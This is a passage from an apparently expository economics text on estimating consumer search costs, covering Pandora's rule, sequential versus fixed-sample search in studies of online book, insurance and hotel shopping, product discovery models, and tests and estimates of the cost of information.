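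Suppose a shopper inspects product A, then product B, never looks at C, and goes back to buy A. Leaving aside the outside option, Pandora's rule implies that

- z_A ≥ z_B ≥ z_C, from the order of inspection
- z_B ≥ u_A, because the shopper continued after seeing A
- max(u_A, u_B) ≥ z_C, because the shopper stopped after seeing B
- u_A ≥ u_B, because the shopper bought A

Together these inequalities place A's payoff between the reservation values of B and C. The researcher sees prices and other characteristics but not each shopper's tastes, so treats those tastes as random. The researcher can then calculate how likely the inequalities are to hold for any search cost and weights on the characteristics, and choose the cost and weights that make the observed searches most likely. Shoppers must know some of the random part of their tastes before inspection. Otherwise, everyone facing the same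 products and prices would search in the same order, and a single exception would refute the model.

If all inspections cost the same, g(c) adds the same amount to every reservation value. The order of inspection then depends only on tastes, and researchers can infer the cost from when people stop inspecting.

If inspection costs differ between products, the order in which a shopper inspects them reflects both tastes and costs. Stopping points can separate the two, because once a product has been inspected, the decision to stop depends on its payoff and not on what it cost to inspect. Suppose ε is normally distributed, and measure everything in standard deviations of ε. Product A has an expected payoff of 1 and costs 0.40 to inspect, and product B has an expected payoff of 0 and costs 0.08. Both have a reservation value of 1, so they are equally attractive to inspect first. If the best remaining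 product has a reservation value of 0.5, the shopper stops 69 per cent of the time after inspecting A, but only 31 per cent of the time after inspecting B.

The spread of ε causes the same difficulty as the shopper's beliefs about the coat, because in practice researchers can usually estimate the search cost only relative to this spread. A cost of 0.4 standard deviations is $4 if the standard deviation is $10, and $40 if it is $100. Many studies set the standard deviation to 1 by convention, so their models can explain short searches only by high costs. Ursu and colleagues warn against converting such estimates into money or using them to predict what would happen if search costs disappeared.

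They describe two ways around this problem. If people are searching for a low price, researchers can measure the spread of prices directly. Otherwise, researchers need something that changes the search cost but not what the shopper finds, such as the distance to car dealerships, which Dan Yavorsky and others used.

### Buying books online

De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing*, studied how people shop for books, using ComScore's records of the internet traffic of 100,000 people in 2002 and about 52,000 in 2004. They linked about 15,600 book purchases to the buyers' visits to online bookshops in the seven days before each purchase. Buyers visited about 1.3 shops on average, and in 76 per cent of cases they visited only one.

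The study compared *sequential search*, in which the buyer decides after each shop whether to continue, with *fixed-sample search*, Stigler's plan of fixing the number of shops in advance.

The first test was whether buyers returned to an earlier shop. If all shops are alike and the buyer knows the distribution of prices, a sequential searcher does so only after trying every other shop. Among buyers who visited at least two shops, 35 per cent bought from an earlier one, and 45 per cent of these violated the prediction because they had not visited every shop they were known to be aware of. The violations make up about one in six searches of two or more shops, but only 4 per cent of all purchases, which include those made after visiting a single shop and so consistent with either theory.

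The second test was whether buyers responded to prices, since a sequential searcher should be more likely to continue after seeing a high price. In 2,593 purchases with known prices at both Amazon and Barnes & Noble, the first shop's price was no higher than the other's in 63.6 per cent of searches that ended there and 61.9 per cent of those that continued. This difference could easily be due to chance. Buyers were also not detectably more likely to continue when the first shop was charging more than it usually did for the book.

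De los Santos and colleagues concluded that fixed-sample search described the buyers better. Using that model and 602 purchases of popular books, they estimated an average search cost of about $1.35 per shop. They also found that a model in which buyers see every price understates their sensitivity to price, because buyers who never visit a shop can't react to its prices. For *The Da Vinci Code* at Amazon, that model implied that a 1 per cent price rise would reduce sales by about 0.5 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent in the search model.

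### Could the buyers have been searching sequentially?

The first test rejects only the simplest version of sequential search. Under Pandora's rule, the buyer's standard can fall during the search if shops differ, so an earlier offer can become good enough. The same happens if each visit costs more than the last, or if the buyer expects less after seeing disappointing prices. Buyers may also go back because one look at a product may reveal only part of what they want to know (Ursu, Wang and Chintagunta, 2018, *Search Duration*).

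The price results are harder to explain, because buyers who decide step by step should usually respond to the prices they find. Learning could partly explain them, since a high price at one shop may suggest that prices are high everywhere. But an earlier version of the study, *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing Behavior*, reports that individual buyers' behaviour over time fits fixed-sample search better than sequential search with learning.

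The price tests may also have been too weak to detect a response. ComScore recorded a price only when somebody bought the book, so the researchers filled in missing prices from other purchases, on average 10.8 days away. Price differences were often small, while buyers would pay an estimated $3.89 more on average to buy from Amazon than from Barnes & Noble. Restricting the tests to price gaps above 25 per cent gave much the same result, but left only 1,014 purchases. De los Santos and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to markets with larger price differences or without one or two dominant sellers.

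### Insurance quotes

*Simultaneous or Sequential?* (Honka and Chintagunta, 2015) shows that a researcher can distinguish simultaneous from sequential search without knowing the order of inspection. Its data on US car insurance include the companies each buyer considered and the prices those companies quoted. A sequential searcher stops early after finding a low price, so buyers with few quotes should have unusually low ones. Simultaneous searchers fix the number of quotes in advance, so their quotes should be typical of the market however many they collect. The prices fitted the pattern for simultaneous search.

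How buyers search affects insurers' market shares. In figures reported by Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #11*, Geico, the largest company, has 24 per cent of the market if buyers search sequentially and 19 per cent if they choose in advance which insurers to check. Smaller companies do better in the second case.

Estimated search costs are much higher for auto insurance than for books. Honka (2014), in *Quantifying search and switching costs in the US auto insurance industry*, found search costs of $35 to $170 and an average cost of $40 for switching insurers. Search costs were the main reason customers stayed with their insurer.

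Estimates of search costs depend on the search method the researcher assumes. In their survey *Empirical Search and Consideration Sets*, Honka, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2019) report that researchers overestimate search costs if they wrongly assume sequential search, and underestimate them if they wrongly assume a fixed sample. For example, if someone planned to get only one quote and it happened to be high, a researcher who assumes sequential search would infer that the person has a very high search cost.

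The second error can instead make the estimated search cost too high if the researcher sees only the average length of search. In the earlier example with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, sequential searchers with a cost of 0.02 make five inspections on average. A researcher who assumed they had chosen a fixed sample of five would infer a cost between 0.024 and 0.033, the only range in which that sample size is optimal. According to the survey, which method fits the data can also depend on whether the researcher assumes rational expectations.

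### Hotels in random order

Travel sites usually put the most attractive hotels at the top of the page, so people may click on those more often because they are easier to find or because they are better. Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) separated the two explanations using searches in which Expedia had listed hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked. This suggests that position changes the cost of inspecting a hotel and not the payoff. Ursu estimated that moving a hotel down one place raised the search cost by the equivalent of $1.92 on average, less than earlier studies without random rankings had found.

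The data did not include the order of clicks, so the estimates rely on which hotels people clicked on and which they booked. People clicked on only 1.12 hotels on average, and the model could account for this only with a high basic search cost.

### Options that people have not discovered

Greminger (2019), in *Optimal Search and Discovery*, suggests that searches may also be short because people don't know about most of the options. In the model, a shopper must discover a product before inspecting it, and must inspect it before buying. Discovery costs something and reveals part of the product's worth, such as the price shown in a list, and inspection reveals the rest.

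The shopper compares the payoff of each inspected product, the reservation value of each product discovered but not yet inspected, and the *discovery value*. The discovery value is the sure payoff at which the shopper is indifferent between taking it and discovering, at a cost, the next product or group of products, with the option to inspect them. The best policy is always to take the action with the highest value.

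Suppose discovering a phone costs 5 and shows whether it is promising, which it is half the time. A promising phone is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and costs 10 to inspect, so its reservation value is 80. Other phones are worthless. The discovery value z satisfies

½ × [(100 − z)/2 − 10] = 5

which gives 60. A shopper who already has a phone worth 70 should inspect a promising one that a friend mentions, but should not go looking for others.

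If the shopper starts with nothing, each discovery has a one in four chance of leading to a phone worth 100 and ending the search. Only about 32 per cent of such shoppers discover the fifth phone on a list, and making that phone more attractive doesn't increase that share. If shoppers knew about every phone from the start, they could go straight to an attractive one in fifth place.

The length of the product list can help distinguish Greminger's model from one in which shoppers know about every product and search costs are higher at lower positions. In Greminger's model, the sales a product gains by moving up one place don't depend on how many products there are. In the other model, that gain generally shrinks as the list grows.

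With an unlimited supply of phones, the shopper makes four discoveries and two inspections on average, so cutting the cost of each discovery by 1 saves twice as much as cutting the cost of each inspection by 1. Greminger proves that cheaper discovery always helps more than cheaper inspection when products appear one at a time and there are enough of them.

Greminger simulated 2,000 shoppers to see how badly ignoring discovery can distort estimates. Each shopper had 30 products available but was initially aware of only one. The next table compares the true values with estimates from a standard search model, which assumes shoppers know about all 30. Costs are in units of price.

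| | True value | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an inspection | 0.03 | 1.79 |
| Cost of a discovery | 0.06 | Not in the model |
| Average number of products inspected | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Gain in consumer surplus if all search costs disappeared | 29% | 85% |
| Change in sales of the first product listed if they disappeared | −37% | +38% |

In one simulation, the standard model overestimates the inspection cost about sixtyfold because it attributes shoppers' failure to inspect good products they had never heard of to a high inspection cost. Greminger offers this as a reason for the high cost estimates in hotel studies. Other simulations gave similar results, but all of them assumed a particular model of how shoppers discover products, so they show how large the error could be, but not how large it is for hotels.

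The simple discovery value also requires that shoppers don't revise their expectations about undiscovered products. A shopper who discovers several promising phones may expect to discover more, even if the ones found so far all turn out badly on inspection. The discovery value would then have to account for many future steps.

### When inspection may not reveal everything

The estimates so far also assume that one inspection reveals the whole payoff. The earlier option that pays 0 or 100 with equal chance and costs 10 to inspect has a reservation value of only 50 if inspection is right 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who observes a reservation value of 50 and assumes full revelation will estimate a cost of 25 instead of 10. Without knowing how informative the inspection is, the researcher can conclude only that the cost is at most 25.

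Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, ask which frequencies of inspection are consistent with optimal search if inspections could reveal any amount of information. Suppose there are two such options, the agent must inspect an option before choosing it, and the outside option is worth 0. Each inspection has a one in six chance of proving that the option pays 100, and otherwise lowers its expected value to 40. Both options then have a reservation value of 40. After an unsuccessful first inspection, the agent has an option worth 40 on average and is indifferent between stopping and inspecting the other. The overall probability that it inspects the second option can therefore be anything from 0 to 5/6 under optimal search.

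At a cost of 10, no other kind of inspection allows the probability of going on to the second option to exceed 5/6. Higher costs lower this maximum, so if people always inspect one option first and go on to the second five times in six, the cost is at most 10. Any lower cost is also consistent with this behavior.

Sato and Shirakawa prove that the same holds for any number of options. The feasible frequencies form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and they give explicit formulas for its corners. A single way of revealing information is consistent with every point in the region. It is also the worst for the agent, who does no better than if inspections revealed nothing. A researcher can use the formulas to find all the costs consistent with the observed frequencies, but must know the possible payoffs and their prior probabilities. The main result also assumes two possible payoffs per option,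 independent signals, required inspection and optimal search.

### Testing for optimal learning

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, give a test of whether a person's choices could be optimal under some cost of information. The test covers search, sequential sampling and rational inattention. It requires knowing how often the person chooses each action in each state of the world, as well as the payoffs and the prior.

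The first condition is that each action a person chooses must be the best one, given how often each state holds when they choose it. If two answers pay the same when right, and a person is right only 40 per cent of the times they give one of them, they should have given the other.

The second condition compares different tasks. Suppose two states are equally likely and the person must say which one holds. In task 1, a correct answer pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second. In task 2, it pays 10 in either state. The person is right two-thirds of the time in task 1 and three-quarters of the time in task 2, whichever state holds. They earn 10 on average in task 1 and 7.5 in task 2, a total of 17.5.

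If they had used the better information in task 1 and the worse in task 2, they would have earned 11.25 + 6.67 = 17.92. The information would have cost the same in total, because they would have acquired the same two signals. So no cost function can make this behaviour optimal. Caplin and Dean prove that some cost function fits the data if the first condition holds and no such swap, among any number of tasks, would raise total earnings.

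Passing the test reveals only a range of costs. Suppose the person is right three-quarters of the time in task 1 and two-thirds of the time in task 2. The better information used in task 1 would have earned them an extra 0.83 in task 2. They did without it there, so it must cost at least 0.83 more than the worse information. In task 1 it earned them an extra 1.25, so it can't cost more than 1.25 extra. Narrowing this range would require more tasks or more assumptions.

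In Caplin and Dean's own experiments, subjects learned more when more was at stake and concentrated on the distinctions that mattered most for their pay. The test suits laboratory experiments because the experimenter controls the states and payoffs. A shop's sales records don't show what each product was worth to each customer.

### Estimating the cost of attention outside the laboratory

Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, shows how to estimate the cost of information when the researcher can't see those payoffs. For a worker deciding whether to take a job, the payoff is

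α + δZ + Ω

where Z is the wage and Ω is how well the job suits that worker. The worker knows the wage but has to pay to learn about Ω. The unit price of information depends on another observed feature of the job, X, such as how clearly the advert describes it.

The method needs variation in both Z and X. Holding X fixed, Wang looks at how the share of workers who take the job rises with the wage. This gives the distribution of an implied reservation wage, and Wang uses its average, spread and other moments to recover the weight on wages and the unit price of information. Repeating the calculation for different values of X shows how that price varies with X. A further step recovers the distribution of Ω.

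Wang doesn't have to assume a particular shape for that distribution or a formula linking X to the price, but does have to assume that the cost of information follows the entropy formula, that workers know the true distribution of Ω, and that Ω is independent of both the wage and X. If clearer adverts tended to be for more pleasant jobs, for example, Wang could mistake the appeal of the work for a lower cost of information.

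Wang applied the method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The estimated price of information was close to zero for adverts that specified both the work and how much of it there was. The model then gave these predictions for other prices:

| Unit price of information | Average chance of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
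| Half as high | 8.90% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

The elasticity measures how strongly the chance of taking a task responds to a doubling of pay. When information is hard to get, workers pass over many tasks that would have suited them, and higher pay gives them a reason to look more closely. A researcher who assumed the Mechanical Turk workers were fully informed would therefore wrongly attribute their response to pay to their tastes alone.
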